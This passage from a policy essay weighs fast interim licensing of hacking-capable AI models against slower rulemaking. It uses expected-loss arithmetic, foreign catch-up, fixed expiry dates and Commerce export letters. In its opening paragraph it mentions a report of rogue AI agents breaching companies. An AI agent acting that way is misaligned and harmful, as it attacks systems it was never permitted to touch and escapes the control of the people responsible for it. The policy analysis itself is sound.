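People who want faster action say that a well-made rule is no use if the disaster happens while officials are still writing it. A mass-casualty attack is irreversible, unlike a bad rule, which an agency can correct later. Even the voluntary framework came too late to prevent some harm. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised it weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies.

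As a rough illustration, suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of an AI-assisted disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a month. A hurried interim rule that halved this loss would save $50 million a month, or about $650 million if it took effect 13 months sooner. Having the rule early would be worthwhile unless its mistakes, such as keeping harmless models off the market, cost more than $50 million a month.

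If the chance is ten times lower, the benefit falls to $5 million a month, and the loss from wrongly holding back one popular product could outweigh it. Nobody knows the real probability, and that uncertainty does not automatically favour acting or waiting. Test results can narrow it. AISI's December results are a much better reason to hurry on hacking than on a danger that no model has yet shown in a test.

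How quickly other countries catch up also limits the benefit of a licence. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157 on Epoch AI's index. American models first passed that score between early February and early March. Similar general ability doesn't guarantee similar skill at hacking, but the gap suggests that keeping an American model off the market might give defenders only four or five months before a foreign developer offers something comparable.

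That is enough time to repair many known software flaws, so a prompt licence could still be useful. A licence that comes two years after officials identify the danger would do much less, because by then attackers could probably get the same ability from a foreign model. Foreign catch-up is therefore a reason to act quickly if a rule is worth making at all, but it also reduces what even the fastest rule can achieve.

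### Acting at once and taking comments afterwards

An agency can get some of the benefits of both approaches by issuing an interim rule that expires on a fixed date and publishing its criteria and reasons alongside the rule. The rule binds developers from the start, and the expiry date gives the agency a strong reason to read their objections.

On the ordinary timetable, the final rule would take effect 392 days after the interim one. If the interim rule expired after one year, developers could release models without a licence for 27 days. Congress could avoid this gap by letting the interim rule last 15 months, or by requiring the White House to finish its review in 30 days.

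In the early statute case, the interim rule would begin on September 29, 2027, and a 15-month limit would end it on December 29, 2028. About eight or nine record-setting models would appear in that time. The department would probably need to adjust the threshold before it finished answering comments on the original number, so the interim rule should include a way to adjust it.

A fixed expiry also gives agencies a reason to finish their work, which GAO found they often fail to do. But it can end a scheme that works. Congress let the chemical security programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, years after the programme had cleared most of its early backlog. An AI rule would be less likely to lapse this way if the agency could prevent it by finishing its own work, without another vote in Congress.

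Commerce could use the same approach for export letters now, without a new law. The June letter applied "until further notice". Commerce could instead limit a future letter to 30 days, state in it which test result caused concern and what would lift the requirement, and renew it only with new written findings. Officials could still act nearly as fast as they did in June, but they could no longer leave a model offline without explaining why. They could still renew a weakly justified letter repeatedly unless a court or Congress stopped them.
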